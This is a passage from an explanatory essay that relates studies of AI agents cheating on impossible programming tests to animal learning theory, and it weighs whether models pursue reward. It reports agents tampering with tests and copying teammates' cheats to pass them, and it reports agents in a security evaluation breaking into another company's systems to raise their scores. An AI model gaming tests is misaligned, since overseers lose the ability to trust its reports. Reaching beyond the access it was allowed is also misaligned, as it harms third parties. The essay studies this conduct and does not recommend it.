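Vaid's own study, published in November 2026, consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (separate working sessions of a model). The agents worked on tasks from ImpossibleBench and were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. In many experiments, they could also open a shared file of their teammates' earlier work. The results below all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, though the problem sets varied somewhat.

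| What the agent had before it | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| The task, and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no mention of acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted, with the sentence about acceptance | 81 of 84 (96%) |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 59 of 172 (34%) |

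Thorndike's theory describes these agents poorly, because none of them had been rewarded for cheating on the task before it cheated. They had only read about a cheat being accepted or seen another agent's code. Thorndike's chick had learned nothing from watching its companion. Later psychologists, notably Albert Bandura in the 1960s, added learning from the rewards and punishments of others, which fits these agents better. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

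A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass the false test, which may matter as much as the approval. Every correct program failed that test, so an agent might not have found a way to pass it before seeing code that did. This would explain why so many agents copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

The habit carried over to a second task, but only within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, against 32 per cent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Learning changed the connections in the brains of Thorndike's cats, whereas the model's parameters stayed the same and what the agent had picked up existed only in the text of the conversation.

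Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated by design. Nobody marked any work as accepted. The cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent in networks where honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

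The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the false test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study by Hu and colleagues that year, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Does a model pursue reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people misunderstand what reward does. Reward strengthens the computations that preceded it inside a model. The process doesn't require the model to want reward, or even to represent it. Others expect a capable model to learn to work out what earns reward and then to pursue it in any way available.

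The disagreement resembles the old one between Thorndike and Tolman. Thorndike held that a cat learns from reward without ever expecting the fish, while Tolman held that a rat learns where the food is. Both sides of the modern dispute accept the same update rule but disagree about what kind of system it tends to produce.

Suppose three models earn full marks on programming tests. One has learned to write what the specification asks for, the second to make tests pass, and the third to find out how it will be marked and satisfy the marker. As long as the tests are sound, all three earn the same reward, so the training update does not favor one over another. The number of tests passed can't show which model learned what, just as the number of carrots Clever Hans earned couldn't show whether he could add.

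False tests separate the first model from the other two, and there is good evidence that many real models don't behave like the first. GPT-5 kept passing false tests in large software repairs after strict orders to stop. Vaid's experiment goes further and suggests behaviour like the third model's. Cheating rose from 7 to 44 per cent when agents were given the sentence about acceptance, which only described how the marking worked and offered no new method or permission to break the rule. Ozer and Nti also report that in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, while looking for ways to raise their scores. If that describes the agents' behaviour correctly, they were looking for a new route to a score, as Tolman's rat would look for a new route to food.

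Other results favour Turner. In Ozer and Nti's study, the researchers added a sentence giving the specification priority, but passing every test still completed the task. A model intent on passing every test should have kept cheating, and none did. The sentence may have changed what the models expected the marker to want, but a simpler reading is that they had been unsure which instruction to follow. Agents in Vaid's study also copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, which makes little sense if they were seeking the reviewer's acceptance.

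Vaid suggests that the mark of acceptance works as permission. To test this, Vaid searched the internal activity of a small model, Llama 8B, for the pattern that appears when someone tells it cheating is allowed. On a scale where working alone is 0 and explicit permission is 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a mark scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak support. If Vaid is right, some of what looks like pursuit of reward is conformity, a habit models could have picked up from human writing before any reward training.

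Even a model that pursues passing marks may not be pursuing reward. In all these experiments, the model's parameters were fixed and passing a test brought no reward. A model that was rewarded in training for passing tests may keep trying to pass them, much as Skinner's rats pressed a lever for the sound of the empty food magazine. The rats eventually stopped, but a model with fixed parameters cannot unlearn a habit this way. To show that a model pursues reward itself, an experimenter would have to separate reward from passing, for example by convincing the model that failing a test would earn more reward than passing it.
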